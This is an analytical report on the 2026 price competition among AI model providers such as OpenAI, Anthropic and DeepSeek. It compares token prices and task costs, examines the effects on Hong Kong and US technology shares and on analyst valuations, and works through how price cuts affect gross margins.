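| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 / 4 / 20 | $4.21 | $24.00 |
| By 21 November | GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.10 / 2 / 10 | $2.10 | $12.00 |
| By 21 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.40 / 8 / 40 | $8.42 | $48.00 |

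### Price cuts before V4.1 Flash

OpenAI released its three GPT-5.6 models in early July. Sol cost twice as much as Terra, the middle model, and five times as much as Luna. On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's prices by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged. Price cuts often come months after a launch, as Axios pointed out in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), but this one came after three weeks.

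The cut lowered the cost of the agent job on Luna from $1.69 to 34 cents, compared with 8 cents on V4-Flash. The two models were closer in cost per finished task. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, Artificial Analysis put the average at 5 cents on Luna after the cut and 3 cents on V4-Flash-0731, and the models scored one point apart on its Intelligence Index.

Luna's new price also put pressure on other US companies. Willison (2026) noted that Luna's input price had been the same as that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, and was now a fifth of it. Luna had also become cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Willison switched a public demonstration of his software from Gemini to Luna.

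On 21 August OpenAI lowered Sol's price too, by a fifth for input and a third for output. It called the cut a promotion and guaranteed it only until 21 November, which it later extended to 30 November.

Google also cut prices temporarily. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in late July, was no more capable than the model it replaced but cost 50 cents per task instead of 59. By 10 September, Google was selling two newer versions, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, at 75 cents for uncached input and $3.75 for output, according to Franzen. Both rates were due to double on 1 January 2027. Even the temporary rates were five to six times DeepSeek's off-peak rates.

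Meta had the lowest prices of any US company in Franzen's list, at 10 cents for input and 20 cents for output, but only for a "Contributor" version of Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. The standard rates for the same models were $1.25 and $4.25. The name "Contributor" suggests that customers give Meta something in return for the lower prices, most likely their data. If so, a company that handles confidential documents would probably have to pay the standard rates, which were far above DeepSeek's.

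Anthropic was slower to lower its main rates. It priced Opus 5 the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* promoted the model as coming close to Claude Fable 5 at half the price. In August, Anthropic made permanent the introductory price of its mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5, $2 for input and $10 for output. Around the start of September, it released Fable 5.1 at the old token prices but cut the cached rate by three quarters, to 25 cents. The agent job therefore cost slightly less on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 5, even though Fable 5.1's uncached input and output cost twice as much.

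### The releases of 22 September

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models about 90 minutes apart on 22 September, according to *DeepSeek迎来最强对手* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇. OpenAI charged $2 for uncached input and $10 for output on GPT-6 Sol, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price. GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output, 50% and 58% less than the previous Luna. Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the new prices were permanent.

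The cost of running the agent job on OpenAI's smallest model fell from $1.69 to 16 cents in under three months. More than four fifths of that drop came on 30 July, before DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

Anthropic charged $4 for uncached input and $20 for output on Claude Opus 5.5, a fifth less than on Opus 5. It cut the rate for cached input by 60%, from 50 to 20 cents (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the overall saving at 40% on typical workloads, taking into account that the new model uses fewer tokens per task.

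The new rates alone produce that saving for an agent. With the same number of tokens, the cost of the agent job falls by 49%, from $8.18 to $4.21, because cached input made up most of the old bill. The translation uses no cached input, so its cost falls by only 20%. To save 40% on it, the model would also have to use a quarter fewer tokens.

Customers can also lose the saving by choosing a higher reasoning effort. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) found that the 40% saving held at the default effort, but at maximum effort the new model cost more than Opus 5. Since every rate fell by at least a fifth, Opus 5.5 must use over 25% more tokens than Opus 5 at that setting.

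For input and output, GPT-6 Sol cost the same as Claude Sonnet 5 and half as much as Opus 5.5. But OpenAI charged 20 cents for cached input on Sol, the same as Anthropic charged on Opus 5.5, so the price gap between the two models was much smaller for agents. The agent job cost $3.27 on Sol, 22% less than the $4.21 on Opus 5.5.

OpenAI preferred to compare the cost of whole tasks. 爱范儿's *GPT-6新模型掀桌 “白菜价”杀进DeepSeek腹地* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the measure that really matters and said nothing on the market could match Sol and Luna on it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, at 9% of the cost per task. Sol scored 33.2% and Opus 5 scored 26.9%, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Sol和Luna，API价格降至低价区间挑战DeepSeek* (2026).

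Token prices explain only part of that gap. Sol cost 40% as much as Opus 5 for every kind of token, so a cost of 9% means Opus 5 used more than four times as many tokens. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) explains that OpenAI had run Opus 5 at its maximum effort and Sol at the "xhigh" setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 sometimes scores worse at maximum effort, so a customer could probably get a similar result from it for much less. Anthropic also replaced Opus 5 with a cheaper model the same day, which made the comparison out of date.

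### GPT-6 Luna compared with V4.1 Flash

| | GPT-6 Luna | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input, per million | $0.01 | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| Uncached input, per million | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output, per million | $0.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 100-step agent job | $0.16 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Translation | $0.60 | $0.75 | $1.50 |

At off-peak rates, Luna cost a third less than V4.1 Flash for uncached input and a sixth less for output, but more than three times as much for cached input. The agent job cost 67% more on Luna than on V4.1 Flash off-peak, but 16% less than on V4.1 Flash at peak. An American company running agents during ordinary working hours would have paid less at DeepSeek, while a European company running them in the morning, during DeepSeek's peak hours, would have paid less at OpenAI.

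The point at which DeepSeek becomes cheaper depends on the cached share of the input. With the same mix as in the comparison with Z.ai and Alibaba, where *n* is the number of cached tokens per output token, the bill in dollars per million output tokens is:

GPT-6 Luna: 0.01*n* + (2 × 0.10) + 0.50 = 0.01*n* + 0.70

V4.1 Flash, off-peak: 0.003*n* + (2 × 0.15) + 0.60 = 0.003*n* + 0.90

DeepSeek was cheaper than Luna only when more than about 93% of the input came from the cache. At peak rates the threshold was 99.3%, so Luna was cheaper for nearly all work during those hours.

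In its September price list, OpenAI charged twice the standard input rates and one and a half times the standard output rate for long requests. These higher rates would probably have applied to agents that keep a whole codebase in context. In the 50-million-token job, for example, each request contains 500,000 tokens. That job would cost 85 cents on Luna at the standard rates but $1.58 at the long-request rates, compared with 60 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak and $1.20 at peak. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the surcharge would raise the job's cost from $34 to $63.

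OpenAI charged less to customers who could wait. In November it still listed Luna at half price through Flex, a lower-priority service it was winding down. At those rates the agent job costs 8 cents, slightly less than on V4.1 Flash off-peak. OpenAI also took 30% off background requests with a two-hour limit and 40% off those with an eight-hour limit. These discounts suit work such as summarising documents overnight, but they are of little use to an agent, which needs each answer before it can take its next step.

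Luna was cheaper than V4.1 Flash but slightly weaker. Luna scored 37 on the Intelligence Index that week and V4.1 Flash scored 39, according to 格隆汇, though Yotta Labs reported 40 for V4.1 Flash. 爱范儿 described DeepSeek's model as clearly more capable overall. A two-point gap is weak support for that claim, but 爱范儿 also counted features such as the million-token context. Many customers would not notice the difference in summaries and data extraction, the work OpenAI had in mind for Luna.

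It is less clear whether Luna was better than its predecessor. OpenAI reported improvements on its benchmarks, but Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) wrote that the only independent measurement available at launch put the new Luna below the old one and showed little change overall. Sol also scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, with 60.5% against 65.7%. OpenAI may therefore have halved the price partly by offering models that were smaller or cheaper to run. If so, the price of the same quality fell by less than half.

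Luna nearly matched Sol on the programming test DeepSWE, at a twentieth of Sol's token price. OpenAI reported 66.6% for Luna and 68.8% for Sol. DeepSeek had reported 74.2% for V4.1 Flash, but scores from different companies are hard to compare. For example, on the office-workflow test both companies used, DeepSeek measured 50.3% for Claude Opus 5, while OpenAI measured 26.9%.

The cost per task may have favoured Luna more than the token prices suggest. If the new Luna used as many tokens as the old one, a task on the Intelligence Index would have cost between 2 and 3 cents, compared with an estimated 3 to 6.5 cents on V4.1 Flash off-peak. This comparison is rough because the Luna figure is based on the old model's cost of 5 cents per task, which was measured on an earlier version of the index.

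Even for work without caching, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash and Meta's Contributor version of Muse Spark cost less than Luna for new input and output combined.

### The models that stayed expensive

Anthropic charged $10 for uncached input and $50 for output on Claude Fable 5 in July and on Fable 5.1 in September. OpenAI adopted the same two rates for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, which it released earlier in September than Sol and Luna. Astra's input price was twice the launch price of input on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, so OpenAI raised the price of its best model in the same month that it halved the price of its cheapest. Every Astra rate was exactly a hundred times the corresponding Luna rate.

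These prices left room for cheaper models that were nearly as capable. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work, and Opus's input and output rates were 60% lower. The agent job cost only 45% less on Opus, because Fable's cached input was already cheap. Customers who paid for Fable after 22 September paid a high premium for the tasks on which it was still better.

OpenAI lowered its top price in the autumn. By 21 November, its price list showed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for uncached input and $40 for output. Both rates were 20% lower than before, and the cached rate was 60% lower. Anthropic had cut Opus prices by the same percentages in September. The cost of the agent job fell by almost half, from $16.36 to $8.42, but was still more than 80 times the off-peak cost on V4.1 Flash.

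OpenAI kept GPT-6 Sol's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, but halved the cached input rate to 10 cents, which lowered the cost of the agent job by 36%. OpenAI and Anthropic now both charged a twentieth of the normal input rate for cached text on these models. DeepSeek's discount was still larger, and it charged no storage fee, while OpenAI charged $2.50 per million tokens to store text for half an hour on GPT-6.2 Sol and $5 to store it for twelve hours.

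### What caused the cuts

DeepSeek's September price cut probably influenced the price of GPT-6 Luna, but it cannot explain the larger cut in July and explains little about the prices of the more expensive models. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic explains those prices better. Lower costs made the cuts easier to afford, though the savings OpenAI disclosed were much smaller than its largest price cut.

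OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presented the July cuts as efficiency gains passed on to customers. OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite some of the low-level programs that run its models, which reduced the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol had also run hundreds of experiments that raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. If these gains were entirely separate and both applied in full, they would lower the cost by about 30%:

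1 − (0.80 ÷ 1.15) ≈ 0.30

A 30% saving would have lowered Luna's input price from $1 to 70 cents, but OpenAI cut it to 20 cents. OpenAI also mentioned better use of its hardware and shorter reasoning, without giving figures, so its full saving may have been larger. But Sol's price did not change that day and Terra's fell by only 20%, so OpenAI must have had a commercial reason to cut Luna's price so much further.

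Competition from cheap Chinese models is a likely reason for Luna's price cut. Since April, V4-Flash had cost a small fraction of Luna's original price. Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their models were worth the extra cost, and AFP's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) made a similar connection in August. Both are journalists' interpretations. OpenAI's July post doesn't mention Chinese companies. It compares Luna with Anthropic's Fable 5, on which OpenAI said a task cost almost a hundred times as much.

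Altman gave another reason when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. "We have heard enterprises on their concerns about AI costs," he wrote, as quoted in *Better Call Sol the Workhorse*. Chinese competition may still have played a part, since customers' complaints about price carry more weight when they can switch to a cheaper model.

The timing of the August pricing decisions suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were not mainly responding to DeepSeek. DeepSeek more than doubled most of its V4-Flash rates on 16 August, which should have given its rivals less reason to lower theirs. Yet OpenAI cut the price of Sol five days later, and Anthropic made Sonnet 5's low introductory price permanent the same month.

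In September, OpenAI had twelve days to react to V4.1 Flash, which was far too short to develop a model but long enough to change a price. Luna's prices for uncached input and output, the two numbers that most price comparisons use, were just below DeepSeek's off-peak rates, so OpenAI probably took V4.1 Flash into account. It did not match DeepSeek's cached rate and kept its usual 90% discount. OpenAI itself attributed the lower prices to better caching and more efficient inference, as it had in July.

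Sol and Opus 5.5 were not priced to compete directly with DeepSeek's small model, V4.1 Flash. Sol cost 13 times V4.1 Flash's off-peak price for uncached input, 17 times for output and 67 times for cached input. Its input and output prices were the same as Sonnet 5's, and OpenAI's main cost comparisons were with Claude models. Larger Chinese models in a similar price range, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3, may have added some pressure. The Decoder had already interpreted Opus 5 as Anthropic's answer to both GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors.

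Bloomberg reported that Artificial Analysis called the position of companies caught between these groups the DeepSeek "death zone". To avoid it, a competitor had to be either cheaper than DeepSeek and its Chinese peers or clearly more capable. OpenAI's price list in late September fits this description, with Luna at one end and Astra at the other. But Sol, in the middle, was the model OpenAI recommended for everyday programming and analysis, so the company evidently expected customers there as well.

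Other US companies did not follow within those twelve days. Google's and Meta's rates in Franzen's list of 22 September were unchanged from 10 September, and xAI charged $2 and $6 for its new Grok 4.7, the same as for Grok 4.6.

The average price customers paid had also begun to fall before DeepSeek released V4 in April. 格隆汇 cites figures from Ramp, a US corporate spending company, showing that this price fell from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. Some of this 41% decline may have come from agents rereading more cached text rather than from lower list prices.

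## What happened to technology shares

On 10 September 2026, the day DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Z.ai's shares closed 10.34% lower in Hong Kong and MiniMax's closed 8.98% lower, according to 钛媒体. DeepSeek probably caused part of both falls. It had much less to do with the smaller falls in Alibaba, Nvidia and the Nasdaq that day, when oil prices and US bond yields were rising sharply. On 22 September, when OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices, the Nasdaq closed at a record high.

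### The falls of 10 September

Press figures for the day differ because some were taken during trading. By 10:15 a.m., Z.ai's shares had fallen more than 6% and MiniMax's more than 5%, according to 每日经济新闻's *恒生科技指数盘中跌超2%，恒生指数跌1.1%* (2026). At the midday break, Z.ai was down 7.88% and MiniMax 6.73%, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek调价引余震 智谱月内跌幅接近30%* (2026). Bloomberg's figure of more than 8% for both companies probably dates from the afternoon.

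Alibaba sells cloud computing as well as its own Qwen models. Its shares were down over 3% at midday, according to 钛媒体's *港股午评：恒生科技指数跌2.07%，大型科网股集体下跌*. Bloomberg reported a fall of more than 2% during trading. The shares closed 2.6% lower, according to 中金在线's *港股收评：科指大跌2%，科网股、AI硬科技齐挫！* (2026).

The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks 30 large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, fell 2.04% to 4,330.49, only about 2% above its low for the year (曾, 2026, *恒科跌超2%再次逼近年内低点，大模型双雄集体大跌*).

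In New York, which opened several hours after Hong Kong closed, Nvidia fell 2.26% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 0.65% to 26,081.73. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of US-listed chip companies fell 2.66%, according to 楚楚 (2026) in *美股四连阴，PPI升温，通胀加剧升息预期*.

### How much DeepSeek explains

Most of the market fell that day for reasons unrelated to AI prices. 中金在线 blamed the worsening conflict in the Middle East, the highest US bond yields in almost three years and fears that US interest rates would rise. In Hong Kong, carmakers, restaurant chains and drug developers fell along with technology companies, while banks rose.

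The same worries affected New York. Brent crude oil rose more than 6%, US producer prices for August were up 5.4% on a year earlier, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that month at about 70%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) also linked the fall to oil and bond yields. Neither it nor 楚楚 mentioned DeepSeek.

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell only about half a percentage point more than the index. The company's US-listed shares had already dropped by 2.89% overnight, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：三大指数连跌三天* (2026). The Hong Kong shares were mostly catching up with that drop, so their fall needs no separate explanation.

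Z.ai and MiniMax fell by 8.3 and 6.9 percentage points more than the index. Those gaps are rough upper limits on the part of each fall that was specific to the company, because volatile shares usually fall further than the index when the market drops. If both shares normally moved twice as much as the index, the market alone would account for about 4 points of each fall.

The days around the launch are a better test. The table shows closing moves in Hong Kong. "Over" means market reports gave only a rounded figure.

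| Date | AI news | Z.ai | MiniMax | Hang Seng Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | DeepSeek starts testing V4.1 Flash | down over 10% | down over 5% | −1.61% |
| 9 September | DeepSeek announces the price cut | down | down over 3% | −0.76% |
| 10 September | V4.1 Flash released, new rates take effect | −10.34% | −8.98% | −2.04% |
| 11 September | DeepSeek keeps V4-Pro | down over 3% | down over 7% | −0.23% |
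| 15 September | none reported | down over 5% | down over 7% | −0.62% |
| 23 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Xiaomi had released models the day before | down over 12% | down over 3% | −1.33% |

Investors knew the new prices a full day before the large fall. 第一财经's *DeepSeek宣布降价！最高降幅60%* (2026) appeared at 9:11 a.m. on 9 September, shortly before Hong Kong opened. MiniMax lost a little over 3% that day and Z.ai also fell, but Baidu gained about 3% and Alibaba rose slightly, according to *港股高开低走，科网股涨跌不一* (杜, 2026). MiniMax and Z.ai had already suffered about three quarters of their 10 September fall when the new rates took effect at noon that day.

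Other DeepSeek news may have mattered as much as the price. On 10 September investors could see the new model's test results, including its lead over V4-Pro in programming, and had just learned that DeepSeek was preparing to list in Shanghai. 曾 gives the planned listing as a second reason for the fall and cites analysts who expected it to draw money away from similar companies. Z.ai and MiniMax were then almost the only listed Chinese companies that mainly developed models.

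The link to DeepSeek is weaker for 8 September, when Z.ai's shares fell over 10%, about as much as on the day of the launch. 杜 (2026), in *港股齐跌，恒生科技跌超1.6%*, reported the fall without giving a reason. DeepSeek told users that day that it was testing a faster, cheaper model, but probably too late to affect trading. At 17:18, more than an hour after the market closed, the financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried a report that the test had "just" begun. A more likely cause is that the investment bank Jefferies lowered its valuation of Z.ai around this time.

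By 11 September, Z.ai had lost 33.64% since the start of the month and MiniMax 22.98%, according to 钛媒体. How much of this came before the launch can be worked out from 东方财富网's midday figures for 10 September, when Z.ai was down 29.58% for the month and 7.88% for the day:

(1 − 0.2958) ÷ (1 − 0.0788) = 0.764

Z.ai had therefore lost about 24%, and MiniMax about 8%, before trading began on 10 September. Even if DeepSeek caused the entire fall in both shares on 10 and 11 September, it would account for only 10 of the 34 percentage points that Z.ai lost, but 15 of the 23 that MiniMax lost.

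The timing therefore fits MiniMax better. Its shares were roughly level for the month until 7 September, then fell four days in a row. On 11 September they lost over 7% while the index hardly moved, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指跌0.6% MINIMAX跌超7%* (2026). MiniMax was also more exposed to a cheap DeepSeek model, because its M3 cost twice as much as V4.1 Flash off-peak for new input and output.

Z.ai's shares had been falling since it published its half-year results, which showed revenue up fivefold but a loss more than twice as large as revenue. 钛媒体 wrote that optimists saw fast-growing API use, while more cautious investors doubted that the growth would last as prices fell.

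The later falls are hard to attribute to a single cause. 陈 (2026), in *恒指、恒科齐跌，半导体板块上涨*, gave no cause for those on 15 September. Z.ai had just raised $5 billion by selling new shares and convertible bonds, which can lower a share price by dividing the company among more owners. On 23 September, Z.ai lost over 12% and Alibaba over 4%, according to *港股收盘｜恒指跌1.01% 智谱跌超12%* (第一财经, 2026). The US price cuts and Xiaomi's cheap new models are plausible reasons, but 第一财经 did not give a cause.

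### July 2026 and January 2025

Z.ai and MiniMax had fallen much further on 17 July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Z.ai closed 28.49% lower at HK$1,107 and MiniMax 15.62% lower at HK$216, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Z.ai's market value dropped by about HK$205 billion in a day, to HK$515 billion.

Kimi K3 was expensive, with output that cost 25 times as much as V4.1 Flash's did off-peak, but it threatened Z.ai's claim to have the best Chinese model. That claim had allowed Z.ai to raise prices without losing customers. The larger fall in July suggests that investors worried more about a stronger competitor than about a cheaper one. However, Z.ai's shares also started from a higher level in July, and in September investors had just seen DeepSeek raise and then lower its prices within a month.

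Moves of 10% were not unusual for these companies. 每日经济新闻, the newspaper 陈 writes for, reported that Z.ai gained almost 37% on 13 May and over 32% on 15 June. Shares this volatile can fall 10% on fairly minor news.

The best-known market reaction to DeepSeek came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia fell by 17% and lost almost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek had just released its reasoning model R1, and investors feared that efficient models would need far fewer chips. Nothing similar happened in September 2026. On 9 September, the first US trading day after the price announcement, Nvidia fell by 0.91% and the Philadelphia chip index rose by 0.37%. The next day, Nvidia fell by 2.26%, less than the index did.

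### The US sell-off of 14 September and the record of 22 September

US technology shares fell again on Monday 14 September, this time after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on Saturday for stronger safety measures and slower development of AI models. OpenAI's Sam Altman and other executives supported him. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) linked the sell-off to these statements. Nvidia closed 3.4% lower, the memory chip maker Micron lost 5.3%, and the Nasdaq fell 0.6% to 26,186.

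The pattern of gains and losses supports that explanation. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in morning trading the chip index was down almost 6%, while Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell data-centre equipment, while the large technology companies could stop building and collect the returns on what they already had. A fear of cheap tokens would not produce this split, because AI companies need chips to serve cheap tokens too.

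Oil and interest rates again played a part. Brent crude was above $108 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%.

By Friday 11 September, the Nasdaq had recovered from its fall on the day DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash. CBS News reported that the index lost 147 points on Monday, so it must have closed at about 26,333 on Friday. That was higher than its close on 9 September, before the launch.

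On 22 September, the day OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, the Nasdaq rose 0.45% to 27,244.28, a record close and 4.5% above its close on 10 September. The Philadelphia chip index rose 2.06% to its highest level since mid-July, according to 格隆汇.

The chip index's run of six straight daily gains began on 15 September, a week before the price cuts, so the cuts did not start this rally. Still, investors in US technology did not treat cheaper models as bad news, at least not immediately.

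### Why cheaper tokens can help chip makers

A model seller earns money from the price of each token, while a chip maker earns money from the computing power needed to process it. Two simple equations show how their interests can differ:

seller's revenue = price per token × number of tokens

computing power needed = computing power per token × number of tokens

If a seller halves its price and customers use 60% more tokens in response, its revenue falls by 20% (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8). If each token takes as much computing power as before, the seller needs 60% more computing power and has less money to pay for it. Customers would have to use twice as many tokens to restore the seller's revenue, but any increase in use helps the chip maker.

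The outcome changes if the seller cut its price because the model became more efficient. If each token takes 20% less computing power, the same 60% growth in use raises the need for computing power by 28% (0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28). If each token takes half as much as before, the need falls by 20%, and the chip maker loses as much as the seller. Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025 because investors feared such a drop in demand.

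V4.1 Flash falls between these cases. It needs about 38% less computation than V4-Flash to process new input, so customers would have to send about 61% more new input to keep DeepSeek's chips as busy. Output takes more computation than before, so it increases demand for chips even if customers ask for the same amount.

Analysts at Morgan Stanley expected AI use to grow faster than efficiency. They cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In a survey they quoted, 63% of companies used both open-weight and closed models, according to 龙 in *中国模型正“走出”价格战，“走向”智能战*. This suggests that many companies add cheap models without replacing the expensive ones they already use.

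格隆汇 made a similar argument after the US price cuts. Cheaper tokens let companies afford to run agents and process long documents, which used to cost too much and which take computing power. 格隆汇 cited a forecast that the electrical capacity of the world's AI computing would grow from about 18 gigawatts in 2025 to about 115 in 2028. It also warned that chip share prices already reflected much of this growth, while chip makers' profit margins had not yet risen with it.

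The chip shortage made a repeat of the January 2025 sell-off less likely, because companies already waiting for computing power could immediately use any chips freed by a more efficient model. Jefferies observed that high-end Nvidia chips were scarce, that Chinese chip clusters were still being expanded, and that computing power kept getting more expensive to rent. Companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax therefore have to pay more for computing power while competitors push down token prices.

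Large cloud companies are better protected because they can sell computing power whichever model their customers choose. In August, Haitong International argued that the price war was moving value from model developers to cloud and infrastructure companies, according to 智通财经's *海通国际：AI模型价格战升级 价值加速向云和基础设施迁移* (2026). Jefferies also preferred cloud companies with strong finances and their own computing power and data to independent AI developers.

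Share prices in Hong Kong partly support this view. Alibaba rose on 9, 11 and 15 September while Z.ai and MiniMax fell. *港股收跌，“AI双雄”继续跌，MiniMax跌超7%* (杜, 2026) reports that Tencent also rose on 11 September. Tencent rose again on 15 September. But Alibaba sells models too, and its shares fell more than MiniMax's on 23 September.

### How analysts changed their valuations

Analysts often value fast-growing companies as a multiple of annualised recurring revenue (ARR), usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Shortly before DeepSeek's cut, Jefferies raised its forecasts of Z.ai's revenue for 2026 to 2029 by 37% to 119% and predicted smaller losses. But it lowered the multiple it used to value Z.ai's API business from 50 to 30 times expected 2026 ARR, according to 钛媒体.

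Z.ai's reported ARR for August, about $1.6 billion, shows the size of the change. At 50 times ARR, it would support a value of $80 billion. At 30 times, it supports $48 billion. To get back to $80 billion at the lower multiple, ARR would have to reach $2.67 billion:

50 ÷ 30 = 1.67

Z.ai therefore needs 67% more ARR to justify the same valuation. Jefferies cut its share price target by only 9%, from HK$1,299.80 to HK$1,183.79, because its higher forecasts offset most of the effect of the lower multiple.

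A lower multiple makes sense if investors trust the revenue less. ARR is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it overstates annual revenue if later months are weaker, and it falls as soon as prices drop or a large customer leaves. Jefferies estimated that two customers each contributed more than $250 million to Z.ai's ARR, together at least 31% of the total. Losing either would reduce ARR by about 16% or more.

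东方财富网 argued that Jefferies' changed view of Z.ai had also pulled down MiniMax's shares, because investors value the two companies against each other. If so, DeepSeek did not cause all of MiniMax's fall.

Other analysts had made similar changes. After Kimi K3 appeared, JPMorgan lowered its long-term multiple for both companies from 30 to 20, so they would need 50% more revenue to support the same value. Huatai Securities raised its revenue forecasts for Z.ai but cut its multiple on 2029 sales from 27 to 20.

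In June, JPMorgan still valued Z.ai at 57 times expected 2027 sales and MiniMax at 29 times, according to 卜 in *谁降价谁更弱势*. The bank attributed the gap to pricing power. Use of Z.ai's models had kept growing despite its price rises, while MiniMax launched M3 at about twice the price of its predecessor and permanently halved the price about a week later. JPMorgan argued that a price cut was a sign of weakness, because no developer would choose to make one while demand for AI exceeded the supply of computing power.

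That rule applies less well to the later cuts. DeepSeek lowered its prices in September after losing users on OpenCode, which fits the rule, but it had also launched a model that was cheaper to run. OpenAI cut Luna's price sharply in July and remained among the leading developers. Z.ai itself released a Flash model in August at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.3, which weakened the case for investors to pay twice as much per dollar of sales for its shares as for MiniMax's.

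DeepSeek's prices influenced analysts' valuations of Z.ai and MiniMax. In August, Morgan Stanley took DeepSeek's price rise as a sign that Chinese developers were becoming more disciplined about pricing. 华尔街见闻 reported on 17 August that JPMorgan had raised its target prices for the two companies, partly because of the rise. Less than four weeks later, DeepSeek reversed much of the increase, which removed one reason for that optimism.

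After the September cut, Morgan Stanley's analysts thought a ruinous price war was unlikely because developers had to protect their gross margins. They attributed the cut to competition from Alibaba's and Z.ai's Flash models and to the approaching launch of V4.1 Flash. They also said that DeepSeek still charged more than it had in April and more than those two competitors. The comparison with competitors is correct for new input and output, but not for cached input.

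## What lower prices did to margins

Anthropic and OpenAI each raised their revenue by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, even though both cut prices during the quarter. Anthropic's profit margin shrank, and OpenAI still spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Z.ai and MiniMax were losing money well before DeepSeek cut prices in September. Their first-half accounts end on 30 June, so they don't show the effect of that cut.

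### How much more a seller must sell

A provider's gross profit depends on how many tokens it sells and how much it keeps on each:

gross profit = tokens sold × (price per token − cost per token)

MiniMax had a gross margin of 17.9% in the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体. Out of every dollar of sales, it spent 82.1 cents on providing the service and kept 17.9. If it cuts its prices by 10% and its costs stay the same, it keeps only 7.9 cents on the same tokens. To earn the same gross profit, it has to sell 2.3 times as many:

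17.9 ÷ (90 − 82.1) ≈ 2.3

If the cost per token also falls by 10%, to 73.9 cents, MiniMax needs only 1.1 times the volume:

17.9 ÷ (90 − 73.9) ≈ 1.1

When price and cost fall by the same percentage, every company needs the same percentage increase in volume to keep its gross profit unchanged. When only the price falls, a company with a thin margin needs a much larger increase than one with a thick margin. The table shows the sales volume that MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek's API business would each need, as a multiple of the old volume, if costs per token stayed the same. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) reports a gross margin of 39% for OpenAI in the first quarter. DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9% from January to July.

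| Gross margin before the cut | 10% price cut | 30% price cut | 50% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.9% (MiniMax) | 2.3 | loss on every token | loss on every token |
| 39% (OpenAI) | 1.3 | 4.3 | loss on every token |
| 82.9% (DeepSeek's API) | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

These margins are averages over many products, and a single model's margin can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's Luna is probably an example. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, while the efficiency gains it disclosed would have lowered costs by about 30%. If the new price still covered Luna's direct costs, those costs had been at most 29% of the old price before the gains (20 ÷ 0.7), so the original gross margin was at least 71%, far above the company's average. If the margin was lower than that, OpenAI either saved much more than it disclosed or began selling Luna at a loss.

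Token counts are a poor guide to revenue because cached tokens bring in so little. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, a cached input token is priced at a fiftieth of an uncached one. Suppose a customer sends 100 million input tokens a day, 90% of them cached, and pays 11.80 yuan. If the customer switches to long agent jobs and sends 300 million a day, 98% of them cached, the daily input bill rises to 11.88 yuan. DeepSeek receives less than 1% more revenue for three times the tokens. Its margin need not suffer, because cached tokens also cost very little to serve.

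### Z.ai and MiniMax

The table shows figures that 钛媒体 took from the two companies' half-year results and the management briefings that followed. Dollar amounts for Z.ai are converted at 15 cents to the yuan, except for ARR, which the company gave in dollars.

| | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to June 2026 | 954 million yuan ($143 million) | $116.6 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
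| Loss | 2,072 million yuan ($311 million) | $293 million, adjusted |
| Share of revenue from API and business services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
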